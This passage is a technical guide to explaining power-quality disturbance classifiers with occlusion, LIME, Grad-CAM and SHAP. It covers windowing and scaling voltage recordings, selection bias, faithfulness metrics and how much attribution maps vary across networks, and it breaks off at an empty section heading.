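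It is safer to divide the whole recording by a single value taken from its ordinary cycles, such as the median peak of the cycles before the event. This corrects for a wrong probe setting or a supply voltage that runs slightly high or low. It fails if the recording starts during a sag, so the engineer should check that the median is close to the known nominal voltage.

The choice of divisor also affects the definition of the label. A supply that drops from 222 V to 204 V keeps 92% of its earlier voltage but only 89% of the nominal 230 V, so it is a sag relative to the nominal voltage but not to the preceding cycles. In the simulator the two definitions agree because ordinary cycles are always exactly at nominal. For field recordings, the scaling has to match the definition the engineer used for the labels.

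### Cutting the recording into windows

Both networks accept exactly 640 samples, so longer or shorter recordings can't be used as they are. For example, Dominguez-Gimeno and colleagues list a 60 Hz dataset from an IEEE working group, with six cycles per recording and 256 samples per cycle. Filtering each recording and then keeping every fourth sample gives the required 64 samples per cycle, but only 384 samples in total. Filling the remaining 256 with zeros would add a four-cycle interruption to every recording.

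Long field sags can also leave a window with no ordinary cycle for comparison, whereas every simulated sag leaves at least one. A field sag lasting half a second covers 25 cycles, so if the engineer cuts the recording into consecutive windows, at least one will lie entirely inside the sag. Even with the correct scale, that window contains only a small, clean sine wave, which the network was never trained to label.

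A window's edge can also cut an event in two. If a sag starts before the window, the network receives the recovery but not the drop. In the two recordings Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show, the sag lies at the end of one window and at the start of the other. Their occlusion maps are also less reliable at the edges. A sample in the middle of the signal gets its score from eight overlapping blanked stretches, but the first eight samples get theirs from only one. A single odd response from the network can therefore strongly affect the scores at the edge, while in the middle the other seven responses would reduce its effect.

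The engineer can test for such effects by starting the window two cycles earlier, which places the event two cycles later within it. If the relevance moves with the event, it probably reflects the event, but if it stays at the same place in the window, the position matters more than the voltage.

The starting phase also matters, because a network trained only on waves that start at a zero crossing may treat any other starting point as unusual. The engineer can start each field window at a rising zero crossing or, better, train the network on waves with random starting phases. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim found that shifts of four samples had little effect on the maps after realignment, but four samples is only a sixteenth of a cycle.

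Later windows can be misaligned even when the first is well aligned. At 49.9 Hz, a cycle takes 64.13 samples instead of 64. The error is barely visible within one window, but after 50 cycles it reaches 6.4 samples, or a tenth of a cycle. Cutting strictly every 640 samples therefore starts each window at a slightly different phase.

Fernández-Morales and colleagues measured the frequency every ten seconds and every second, and the one-second values fluctuated much more. A ten-cycle window lasts only 0.2 seconds, so a ten-second average can differ from the frequency during the event. Counting zero crossings gives a faster estimate, but they warn that phase disturbances and frequencies between the harmonics cause errors. Such errors are likely during a disturbance, so the engineer should estimate the frequency from ordinary cycles before the event.

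Stretching every cycle to 64 samples removes slow drift, but it also hides frequency changes that belong to the event, and the map then needs converting back to clock time.

### The bias from choosing clear events

The Cadiz team had already built its dataset from what it calls representative, isolated events, so hand-picking from it was a second round of selection. The resulting maps show what can happen on a distinct sag, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

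Suppose a site records 100 sags, of which 40 are clear (deep with sharp edges) and 60 are shallow, gradual or mixed with other disturbances. If the network correctly labels 95% of the clear sags and 60% of the others, its overall accuracy is 74%. Testing it only on the clear sags would give 95%, a bias of 21 percentage points.

The explanations probably benefit in the same way. A deep sag differs more from the cycles around it, so its map is likely to have more contrast. An observer also finds it easier to agree with a highlight when the event is obvious. If the sag is unclear, the observer may use the highlight to decide where the event is, and the comparison then doesn't test the explanation.

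Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared simulated signals with 104 windows, taking at most four consecutive windows from each recording. The shortest recording in the dataset holds five such windows, so they left out part of every recording, and they don't explain how they chose which part. Consecutive windows suit this kind of overall comparison but are less suitable for testing sag explanations, because some contain no sag and others only part of one.

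A written rule can find the events without favouring the clear ones:

1. Calculate the RMS voltage over one full cycle, and update it every half cycle.
2. Divide it by the reference voltage from the ordinary cycles.
3. Start an event when the result falls below 0.9, and end it when the result rises above 0.92. The gap stops small fluctuations from splitting one sag into several.
4. Cut one window for each event, and place the start of the event at random within the range that the simulator uses. For events longer than the window, cut one window around the start and another around the end.
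5. Cut an equal number of windows without events from the same recordings.
6. Report how many events the rule found and how many the engineer discarded, with reasons.

The engineer should settle the thresholds before looking at any network output. Otherwise it is easy to adjust them until the awkward recordings disappear.

The rule detects events but doesn't locate their edges precisely, because the RMS value is averaged over a whole cycle and falls gradually even when the voltage drops at once. In a sudden sag to 60%, the RMS value takes about 6 milliseconds to fall below 0.9. In a sag to 85%, it takes about 14 milliseconds, or two-thirds of a cycle. A correct map may therefore seem to start too early when compared with the start time given by the rule.

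It also misses events that hardly change the RMS voltage, such as notches and short transients, which need separate rules. These events matter even in a collection of sags, because the recordings may contain disturbances that the labels don't mention. Dominguez-Gimeno and colleagues raise this problem, and add that it is unclear how people labelled the public datasets. A network that correctly detects an unlabelled disturbance would be marked wrong, as with the background harmonics.

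### Moving simulated and real signals towards each other

Even after careful preparation, simulated and real signals still differ in noise and sensor response. Some methods try to reduce these differences by changing both sets of signals to resemble each other. *MLReal* (Alkhalifah, Wang and Ovcharenko, 2021) presents one such method for seismic data.

A seismic recording contains many traces, one from each sensor. MLReal picks one sensor as the reference and compares every other trace with it by cross-correlation, which slides one signal along the other and measures how well they match at each time offset, or lag. It then mixes in information from the other dataset using autocorrelation, which is the cross-correlation of a signal with itself. With s for simulated traces and r for real ones, the two inputs are:

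> training input = (s_i ⊗ s_ref) ∗ (r_i ⊗ r_i)
>
> field input = (r_i ⊗ r_ref) ∗ average of (s_i ⊗ s_i)

Here i is the sensor, ⊗ is cross-correlation and ∗ is convolution, used to filter one signal with the other. The training formula uses a new randomly chosen real recording in each pass through the data. For field recordings, the average over the simulated set stays the same.

The method works because cross-correlation and convolution both multiply the amplitudes of the two signals at each frequency. The training input and the field input therefore each contain two simulated factors and two real ones. If the real data have strong noise at some frequency, the training data now have more energy there too. Autocorrelation discards phase, so the borrowed signal changes the amplitude at each frequency without moving the events.

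Alkhalifah and colleagues tested MLReal on tiny earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing at a shale gas reservoir in the United States. They simulated 5,000 events, trained a network on 4,000 of them to estimate the source location, and applied it to ten real events. The estimates were on average about 15 metres from the reference locations, compared with about 45 metres with cross-correlation alone.

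The improvement is large, but the test included only ten events, and the reference locations were themselves estimates from conventional methods. In another test, the team predicted frequencies below 5 Hz in marine seismic data from the higher frequencies. The results looked realistic, but the field data had little usable signal below 3 Hz for comparison, and the team calls this test a proof of concept. The team did not produce attribution maps in either test.

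MLReal can make the spectra match, but like filtering and rescaling, it can't fix a difference in what the labels mean.

For explanations, the main difficulty is that cross-correlation replaces time with lag. Alkhalifah and colleagues acknowledge that the transformed data keep the relative timing of events but not their absolute positions. A relevance score at a lag of 20 milliseconds applies to every pair of points 20 milliseconds apart in the two traces, so an engineer can't highlight it at a single moment on the original waveform. Part of the input also comes from the other dataset, so some of the relevance may reflect simulated signals rather than the recording.

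A single voltage channel makes this worse, because it has no second trace to use as a reference. Cross-correlating the channel with itself would discard the position of the sag. A recording and its time-reversed copy have the same autocorrelation, so a sag in cycles 2 to 4 could look identical to one in cycles 7 to 9. With a three-phase recording, one phase could be the reference for the other two, but a sag often affects more than one phase.

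The team offers a partial remedy for tasks such as noise removal, where the output is a waveform as long as the input. After the network has run, they restore the original timing with an inverse cross-correlation. There is no reason to expect this to work on an attribution map, which is a list of scores with no phase to restore.

Occlusion is a better option. The engineer can treat the transform and the network as one system, blank a stretch of the raw recording, run both steps again and measure the change in the output. The scores then refer to the original time axis. The engineer also has to decide whether to blank the reference trace, because it enters the calculation for every other trace and blanking part of it changes the whole input. Blanking it together with the others measures the importance of a moment in time, while leaving it intact measures the importance of one sensor's signal.

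The same approach works for simpler preparation. Blanking stretches of the raw voltage, then repeating the filtering and resampling with the scale held fixed, gives a map of the recording itself. But the filter blurs the edges of each blanked stretch, so the map may differ slightly from one made on the 640 prepared samples.

### A checklist for preparing a recording

The engineer can check most of these steps without knowing the true label. Each one assumes that the earlier steps are correct.

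| Step | What can go wrong | How the failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the sampling rate, mains frequency and voltage scale of the raw data | The files omit a probe setting or the supply voltage | The RMS of ordinary cycles is far from the nominal voltage |
| 2. Filter, then resample | High frequencies fold into lower ones, or the filter delays the signal | The new spectrum has peaks that the raw one lacks, or events start later than in the raw recording |
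| 3. Count the samples per cycle | The rate suits 50 Hz but the grid runs at 60 Hz | Rising zero crossings are about 53 samples apart instead of 64 |
| 4. Scale the whole recording with one divisor | The divisor is wrong, or the software scales each window separately | Ordinary cycles don't peak near 1, or their height jumps from one window to the next |
| 5. Find events with a written rule | The thresholds exclude shallow or untidy events | The number of events changes sharply when a threshold moves by 0.01 |
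| 6. Cut the windows | An edge cuts the event, or the starting phase drifts | Relevance stays in the same part of the window when the engineer moves the cut |
| 7. Send simulated signals through the same chain | The chain removes features that the network depends on | Accuracy on simulated signals drops after preparation |
| 8. Draw the map over the raw waveform | The map uses lag or stretched time, or includes effects of the filter | Relevance starts before a sharp edge, or lies a constant distance from every event |

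## Choosing an explanation method for unfamiliar signals

Different explanation methods can give different maps for the same network and recording. Occlusion, which produced the Cadiz maps, blanks one stretch of the recording at a time and measures the drop in class probability. The usual alternatives are Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work on a waveform

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) leaves the signal intact and uses the responses inside the network. Each filter k in a convolutional layer gives a response A_k[t] at every time t. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would change if that response rose slightly, averages this over time to get a weight w_k, and adds up the weighted responses:

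> map[t] = Σ w_k · A_k[t], summed over the filters k

The software then stretches the result to the length of the signal. This result is harder to interpret for the networks in both 2026 studies, because they keep only each filter's strongest response. Suppose a filter responds with 1.0 in the sag and 0.9 in an ordinary cycle. Only the 1.0 affects the output, but Grad-CAM gives both responses the same weight, so the ordinary cycle looks almost as relevant as the sag.

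LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) cuts the signal into segments, blanks random combinations of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the class probability from which segments remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each segment's coefficient is its relevance. The fit favours formulas with few non-zero coefficients, so many segments can score exactly zero. Both studies divided each signal into 40 segments of 16 samples and used 128 altered copies. Because the combinations are random, a second run can give a different relevance map.

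SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a blank signal and restores the segments one at a time. A segment's score is the rise in probability when it returns, averaged over every possible order:

> φ_i = average over all orders of [f_c(earlier segments and i) − f_c(earlier segments)]

Forty segments have about a trillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the scores from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does.

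SHAP and occlusion differ most when the signal contains the same evidence several times. Suppose a network gives "sag" a probability of 0.95 as long as any one of three lowered cycles remains, and 0.05 if none does. A one-cycle occlusion window never removes all three, so each cycle scores zero. SHAP gives each cycle 0.3. A network that keeps only the strongest response of each filter could easily behave like this, because another lowered cycle can produce the same response when one is removed.

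### Which method finds the event

Chen, Yu, Li and Lim applied three of these methods to the same five networks and averaged the five maps. The table covers the seven disturbance types that don't fill the whole recording.

| | Occlusion | LIME | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average RMA | 0.147 | 0.409 | 0.398 |
| Average IoU | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.196 |
| IoU, swell | 0.773 | 0.486 | 0.308 |
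| IoU, oscillatory transient | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.329 |
| IoU, sag | 0.364 | 0.318 | 0.273 |
| IoU, spike | 0.126 | about 0.03 | 0.055 |
| IoU, impulsive transient | 0.108 | 0.003 | 0.101 |
| IoU, interruption | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.246 |
| IoU, notch | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.060 |

(The paper gives no LIME score for spikes, so that figure is worked out from the average.)

Occlusion has the best average IoU, but more than half of its lead over LIME comes from swells. Without swells, occlusion averages 0.22 and each of the other methods averages 0.18. All the test signals came from the simulator, so the ranking could change on field recordings.

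Occlusion ranks last on RMA because RMA measures how concentrated the relevance is, while IoU measures how much of the event the top-ranked samples cover. For example, a three-cycle sag fills 192 of the 640 samples. If LIME gives relevance to only five segments (80 samples), all inside the sag, the RMA is 1. The IoU calculation still needs 192 samples, so the software takes another 112 from those tied at zero. If it picks them at random, about 22 will lie in the sag, and the IoU is only 0.36.

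Occlusion has the opposite problem. Blanking an ordinary cycle often changes the probability a little, and once the software takes absolute values, these small changes all count as relevance. The sag can have the highest scores while most of the total relevance lies outside it. IoU is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to know how long the event lasted, and RMA to one who wants a few places to inspect.

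Chen, Yu, Li and Lim attribute Grad-CAM's weakness on short events to its coarse resolution in time, but their layer sizes suggest that the resolution is not coarse. The layer they used has 630 positions for 640 samples, and each position covers only 11 samples, compared with 60 for their occlusion window. The map may even be too fine. A filter that covers a sixth of a cycle can respond to one part of the wave and not to the rest, which would leave gaps inside the event. Those gaps would lower IoU but not necessarily RMA.

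Earlier work on disturbance classifiers also favoured occlusion. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi report that Machlev, Perl and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring explainability and trustworthiness of power quality disturbances classifiers using XAI*, found occlusion maps the most physically consistent of those produced by the standard methods. However, physical consistency concerns localisation rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

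### Deletion, insertion and monotonicity

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared faithfulness by running the deletion and insertion tests on 300 simulated signals, 20 from each disturbance type. The deletion test blanks one window (a tenth of the signal) at a time, and the insertion test restores one at a time. The score is the area under the curve of class probability, which is roughly the average probability across these steps. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

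They also measured monotonicity, the rank correlation between the relevance the map gives each window and the drop in probability from blanking that window alone. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means no relation.

| Method | RMA | IoU | Deletion | Insertion | Monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, one network | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| Occlusion, mean over 100 variants of the network | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
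| LIME | 0.754 | 0.639 | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.635 | 0.621 | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

For localisation on a larger network, occlusion again scores highest on IoU and LIME on RMA. Without the eight disturbance types on which any map scores nearly 1, the IoU is about 0.39 for occlusion on one network, 0.23 for LIME and 0.19 for Kernel SHAP.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's results are less clear than their conclusion that occlusion-based methods dominate on faithfulness. On one network, occlusion and LIME differ by only 0.001 in both deletion and insertion, and Kernel SHAP beats both on insertion. The mean over 100 variants has the best deletion and insertion scores, but it takes 7,400 runs of the network, compared with 128 altered copies for LIME or Kernel SHAP. The researchers acknowledge this difference in computation, and they give no margins of error for the comparison.

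Only monotonicity clearly separates occlusion from the other methods, and it uses the same procedure as occlusion, blanking one window and measuring the drop. Occlusion's raw window scores would get a perfect 1 by definition, but its finished map gets only 0.22, probably because averaging overlapping windows and taking absolute values changes the order. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, warn that a faithfulness test is biased toward methods whose calculation resembles the test.

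Löffler and colleagues compared nine methods on sensor and other time series using six metrics, and no method did best on all six. They tested Grad-CAM, LIME and Kernel SHAP, but not occlusion. Grad-CAM was among the best when the faithfulness test replaced individual time points, but scored comparatively low when the test replaced a connected stretch. LIME's maps changed a lot after small changes to the input, which is a serious weakness for noisy field recordings. Kernel SHAP's maps were more robust but did poorly on faithfulness in the study's worked example. Even a random map scored 0.57 on the time-point test in that example, so faithfulness scores need to be compared with a random map's score.

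Kernel SHAP's poor results may come from how it estimates scores. In *InterpretTime*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) compared it with Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates the same kind of scores differently. They replaced the highest-ranked time points and measured how far the network's class score fell, so higher results are better. For a convolutional network, the average over three synthetic datasets was 0.888 for Shapley Value Sampling, 0.630 for Kernel SHAP and 0.606 for a random ranking. On heart recordings, the results were 0.484, 0.336 and 0.298. Shapley Value Sampling is therefore worth considering for an engineer who wants SHAP scores, although it took the most computing of the six methods in the study.

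### Choosing the window length

The length of the occlusion window strongly affects the map. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tried four lengths on the variants of their network. For each sample, they took the 25th percentile of the scores from 100 variants and calculated the IoU of the resulting map.

| Window | IoU, all 15 types | IoU, seven short-event types (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 samples (a quarter of a cycle) | 0.632 | 0.22 |
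| 32 samples (half a cycle) | 0.668 | 0.29 |
| 64 samples (one cycle) | 0.716 | 0.40 |
| 128 samples (two cycles) | 0.712 | 0.39 |

For the short-event types, IoU almost doubles between a quarter of a cycle and a full cycle.

Short windows do badly partly because their effect depends on where they fall in the wave. A quarter-cycle window centred on a peak removes 41% of the cycle's energy, while one centred on a zero crossing removes only 9%. The map can therefore ripple even over ordinary voltage, and some ripples will score higher than parts of the event. A one-cycle window removes the same energy wherever it starts. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim used a 60-sample window, which is close enough to a cycle that any ripple should be small. They moved it one sample at a time, which takes 582 runs of the network per map instead of 74.

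A one-cycle window can't locate an event that recurs once per cycle, as notches often do. Every position of the window removes exactly one notch, so the map is nearly flat. The scores from Chen, Yu and Muttaqi fit this explanation. For notches, the RMA is 0.0325 for the single network and for every percentile map, as it would be if all the maps were flat and the notches filled 3.25% of the recording. For spikes, the RMA is always 0.0308, and the single network's IoU of 0.0157 is almost exactly the chance value of 0.0156.

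The researchers instead attribute the problem to these events being too short for the window to resolve. Both explanations may be true, and either way the maps are no use for finding notches or spikes. A shorter window could separate the notches, but the engineer would first have to deal with the ripple.

### What to write into the blanked stretch

The blanking value matters a lot when the event is an interruption. If an interruption leaves 5% of the normal voltage, overwriting it with zeros changes each sample by at most 0.05, while overwriting an ordinary cycle changes some samples by 1. The ordinary cycle can therefore get more relevance than the interruption. Because the software takes absolute values, this can happen whether blanking the cycle raises or lowers the probability of "interruption".

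In Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's results for a single network, the IoU is 0.38 for interruptions, compared with 0.67 for sags and 0.69 for swells. The ensemble results also suggest that the zeros are a cause, because Grad-CAM, which doesn't blank any of the signal, had the best IoU of the three methods on interruptions but the worst on sags and swells.

Other replacement values have different effects on a voltage signal:

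| Value written into the stretch | Effect on an ordinary cycle | Effect on an interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | Adds an interruption | Changes almost nothing |
| The dataset's average at that time, with random starting phases | About the same as zeros | Changes almost nothing |
| Random noise | Adds a burst of noise | Adds a burst of noise |
| The same samples in shuffled order | Turns the wave into strong noise | Changes almost nothing |
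| An ordinary cycle from the same recording | Changes almost nothing | Restores the voltage |

Löffler and colleagues used averages as replacements because averages are less likely to produce unrealistic signals. That works for many kinds of data, but sine waves with random phases average to roughly zero. If every recording started at the same phase, the average would be close to an ordinary cycle and would make a much better replacement.

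For voltage, the last row of the table is the most sensible choice because the map then measures what happens when the voltage in that stretch returns to normal. The copied cycle also preserves the recording's background noise and harmonics, although this means the method can't detect whether the network relies on those harmonics. The recording must contain at least one ordinary cycle, and the engineer has to match its phase to avoid adding sudden jumps at the joins. Neither 2026 study reports trying this method, so the engineer should first compare it with zeros on simulated signals.

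### Blanking moves a recording further from the training data

Occlusion blanks part of a signal and measures how the network's score changes. Turbé and colleagues point out that the score may drop even if the blanked part contained no useful information, because blanked signals are unlike the training data. A field recording already differs from the simulated training signals, so occlusion compares the output for an unfamiliar signal with the output for an even less familiar one.

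A method can pass its tests on simulated signals and fail on unfamiliar ones, because those tests never combine the two differences. The deletion and insertion tests don't solve this, since they also replace parts of the signal with zeros. A map that marks the places where zeros most disrupt the network's output could score well on the deletion test.

One proposed fix is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked points from both the training and test signals, trains a new network on the altered signals and measures how much its performance drops. Because the new network was trained on altered signals, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the test now measures how much information remains in those signals, which may differ from what the original network used. Turbé and colleagues make this objection and note that ROAR's creators acknowledged it. An engineer with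 a classifier already in service needs to know what the original network used.

Turbé and colleagues kept the original network and altered the signals by either replacing the chosen points with random noise or shuffling them. The explanation methods ranked similarly under both alterations, and replacing the highest-ranked points lowered the score more than replacing random ones. This makes it less likely that the whole drop occurred because the altered signals were unfamiliar to the network, though that could still explain part of it. The researchers didn't test a network trained on simulated signals and used on real ones.

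Machlev and colleagues' method for explaining disturbance classifiers avoids blanking. They train an encoder to compress each waveform into a few features and a decoder to rebuild the waveform from them. They then change the features one at a time, score the effect on the classifier's output and convert the scores back to the original signal. Signals altered this way should look more like the training data than blanked ones do. But if the classifier was trained on synthetic signals, the encoder and decoder would also learn from simulated signals. They might leave out sensor noise or other details of a field recording, and the explanation would then miss those details even if the classifier relied on them.

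A control can show how much of an occlusion map comes from the blanking itself. The engineer blanks several ordinary cycles in the same recording and notes the average drop in probability. If blanking the sag lowers the probability by 0.45 and blanking ordinary cycles lowers it by 0.30, only 0.15 is specific to the sag. A large drop on ordinary cycles may also occur because the network compares them with the sag. But if the drop shrinks when the engineer replaces those cycles with copied cycles instead of zeros, the zeros probably caused much of it.

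### Target class, sign and scale

The engineer also has to choose which class to explain. When the network's prediction is uncertain, explaining the second most likely class as well as the predicted one is useful. For the Cadiz window whose ensemble prediction was slightly ambiguous, separate maps for "sag" and "oscillatory transient" could show whether the same stretch of voltage supported both classes.

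Explaining the true class, as both 2026 studies do, can give odd results when the network is wrong. The highest and lowest possible relevance of a window depend on the probability of the class before blanking:

> f_c(x) − 1 ≤ R_t ≤ f_c(x)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.05, a stretch of the signal that supports that class can score at most 0.05, while one that counts against it can score as low as −0.95. After the software takes absolute values, the brightest part of the map may be evidence against the true class. Keeping the sign and showing negative relevance in a different colour prevents this confusion.

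The same limit applies to the predicted class. On the second Cadiz recording, the less confident network's relevance could not exceed 0.638, its probability for "sag". Low confidence shrinks the relevance values across the whole map, even when the relevance is in the right place.

Both studies hide this difference when they draw their maps, because they rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1:

> displayed score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

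When each map is scaled separately, one that peaks at 0.02 can look exactly like one that peaks at 0.90. The engineer should print the class probability and the highest unscaled score next to each map, and use the same colour scale when comparing recordings.

A low peak can also occur when the network is confident. In the earlier example with three lowered cycles, the probability was 0.95 but occlusion gave every cycle a score of zero. Rescaling such a map would turn tiny random differences into bright colours. To check for this, the engineer can repeat the occlusion with a window long enough to cover the whole event. If the probability then drops sharply, the shorter window had removed too little of the evidence.

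## Measuring whether different models give the same explanation

An attribution map also depends on which trained network produced it. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi made three equally accurate networks by slightly changing the weights of a single trained network, and the three gave different maps for the same signal, which had both flicker and a sag. Maps from separately trained networks could differ even more.

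They looked at this variation in more detail for an oscillatory transient. They made 500 variants of the trained network, computed a map from each and sorted the maps into five groups. All the variants labelled the signal correctly. In the most compact group the relevance lay on the transient, but across the other groups it moved gradually away. The sorting method returns as many groups as the user asks for, so the number five has no special meaning. The gradual movement suggests a continuous range of maps rather than five separate strategies.

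Both 2026 studies call this range the explanation distribution. To sample from it, the engineer picks a plausible network at random, computes its map for the recording, and repeats.

### Why equally accurate networks can differ on field recordings

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained groups of models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only details such as the random seed within each group. The models in a group did about equally well on the ordinary test but differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

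A small example shows how this could happen with sags. Suppose a classifier adds up three measurements:

> sag score = w · J + (1 − w) · α + v · z

J is the voltage jump at the start of the sag, α is the sag's depth and z is the amount of sensor noise. Suppose also that the simulator adds no noise and starts every sag at the peak of a wave of height 1. Then z is 0 and J equals α, so the score is always α. Training can't determine w or v, because all values of w and v give the same output on every simulated signal.

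Take two networks with different values of w, both with v = 0:

| | Network A (w = 0.1) | Network B (w = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for a simulated sag of depth 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of that score from the jump | 10% | 90% |
| Score for a field sag of the same depth with no jump | 0.36 | 0.04 |

If a score above 0.1 means "sag", network B misses the field sag. The networks' accuracy on simulated signals doesn't indicate this risk. Comparing their maps on those signals can reveal it before they are tested on field recordings, because B's relevance lies mostly on the edge of the sag and A's mostly on the lowered cycles.

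On the field sag, the jump contributes nothing in either network, and all the relevance falls on the lowered cycles. Once the software rescales the maps for display, they look the same, which hides the disagreement between the networks.

A shift can instead widen the disagreement when it introduces a pattern that the training data never covered, such as a new kind of noise. Suppose two networks have the same w, but one has v = 0 and the other has v = 0.6. They give identical maps for every simulated signal. If a field recording contains a burst of noise with z = 0.5, the burst adds 0.3 to the score of the second network only, and only that network's map marks it.

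Most training procedures narrow the choice of weights by penalising large ones, which can greatly affect explanations. In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) trained several types of model to recognise 57 people from how they walked. Two linear models reached 100% accuracy on full-body joint angles, but the variation in each input's relevance, relative to its typical size, was 4.27 for one and 0.56 for the other. They attribute the lower figure to regularised training, which restricts the weights.

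These figures include differences between one person's walking trials and between training runs. The models trained on real recordings, so the study doesn't test transfer from simulated to real signals. For a given person, most of the models relied on similar features, although some used additional ones. Equally accurate models can therefore give similar explanations, but an engineer has to check whether they do.

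### Three ways to obtain several networks

Both 2026 studies trained deep ensembles of five networks from scratch, with a different random seed for each network. In Chen, Yu, Li and Lim's ensemble, the seed controlled the starting weights and the order of the training signals.

Agreement between models' explanations can depend on what varies during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only dropout in each pool. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between maps. On images, the three sources differed less. An engineer who changes only the data order may therefore underestimate the disagreement. They also found that a pool with more near-optimal networks didn't necessarily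 show less agreement, so counting those networks can't replace comparing their maps.

**Dropout at test time.** Dropout switches off a random set of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, but leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on each run. Both studies used a dropout rate of 20%, and Chen, Yu and Muttaqi had to add dropout layers to their network. For an occlusion map, the same units should stay off for the original signal and all the blanked copies. Otherwise, the change in probability partly reflects the change in units.

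**Laplace approximation.** This method starts from one trained network and draws new weights at random around the trained ones. Each weight gets its own spread:

> 1 / variance = s · F + λ

F measures how strongly the training data constrain the weight. If a small change to the weight noticeably worsens the fit, F is large and the weight hardly moves. The constant λ limits how far an unconstrained weight can move, and s rescales F. This version treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent cases where changing two weights together leaves the output unchanged.

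The researchers tuned these settings on held-out simulated signals so that the sampled networks behaved much like the trained one. The studies used λ = 100,000 for the larger network and 100 for the lightweight one. An unconstrained weight therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√λ, about 0.003 in the larger network and 0.1 in the lightweight one. How much the maps vary depends partly on this tuning, which used no field recordings.

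| | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra training | One full run per network | None if the network already has dropout layers | None, but one pass over the training data |
| Networks in the two studies | 5 and 5 | 20 and 100 | 20 and 100 |
| Main limitation | Usually few networks | Spread depends on the dropout rate | All networks stay close to one solution |

On an ordinary processor, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi needed 0.13 seconds for one map and 12.8 seconds for 100. If nobody can retrain the network and it has no dropout layers, Laplace is the only one of the three methods that works, but it needs the training data. This is less of a problem for a classifier trained on synthetic signals, because anyone with the simulator and its settings can generate similar ones.

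*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) offers a careful way to compare explanations from several networks. The study trained 200 text classifiers with different seeds and kept a group whose accuracies didn't differ significantly. It then compared explanations only for texts that every classifier in the group labeled the same way, so differences in the explanations couldn't be due to different labels.

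If field recordings have no labels, the engineer can check that the networks are equally accurate only on simulated signals. The filter also removes recordings that the networks label differently, and a shift in the data may have caused that disagreement. The engineer should therefore report how many recordings the filter removed.

### Summarising a set of maps

At each time sample, every network gives one relevance score. The following summaries combine the scores r₁ to r_S from S networks:

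> mean = (r₁ + … + r_S) / S
>
> variance = sum of (r_i − mean)² / (S − 1)
>
> coefficient of variation = √variance / (|mean| + κ)

The small constant κ prevents division by zero. Percentiles are taken from the scores sorted from lowest to highest. The 5th percentile is the score at position 0.05 × S, rounded up. With 100 networks this is the fifth-lowest score, but with five networks it is the lowest.

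Suppose five networks give these scores at one sample inside a sag and one in an ordinary cycle, with κ small enough to ignore:

| | Inside the sag | Ordinary cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 0.04, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.0265 | 0.00025 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 5th percentile | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.02 |

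Inside the sag, four networks give this sample similar scores and one gives it a score near zero. The mean doesn't show this disagreement, but the large variance does. The coefficient of variation is higher in the ordinary cycle, even though the scores there barely differ, because it is calculated by dividing by a mean close to zero.

In Chen, Yu, Li and Lim's study, the map of the coefficient of variation oddly located interruptions better than the mean map did, with an IoU of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers suggest that the networks disagree near the start and end of the event. Another possible explanation is that blanking with zeros gives interruptions little relevance, and dividing by a small mean would raise the coefficient.

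A percentile map shows the chosen percentile of the networks' scores at each sample, so it may not match any single network's map. If two networks mark the first half of a sag and three mark the second half, the lowest-score map is blank throughout, while the mean map covers the whole sag. The engineer should therefore also look at the individual maps, which is easy with five networks.

Agreement sets are simpler to read. The engineer chooses a relevance threshold and marks the samples whose relevance exceeds it in at least a given share of the networks. With a threshold of 0.1 and a required share of 80%, the sample inside the sag qualifies but the ordinary one doesn't. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim define these sets but leave evaluating them systematically to future work.

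LIME and SHAP add another source of variation, because they choose their altered copies of the signal at random. The total variance is then:

> total variance = variance between networks + average variance between repeated runs on one network

Chen, Yu, Li and Lim ran LIME once for each network, so their results can't separate the variance due to the networks from the variance due to LIME's own randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separated the two sources by changing the seed of either the model or the explanation method. Changing the model's seed generally had the larger effect on two smaller tabular datasets, while changing the explanation method's seed did on two larger ones. An engineer who uses LIME should therefore repeat it on each network before attributing the disagreement to the networks. Occlusion has no random step, so it adds no variance of its own.

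### What an explanation band covers

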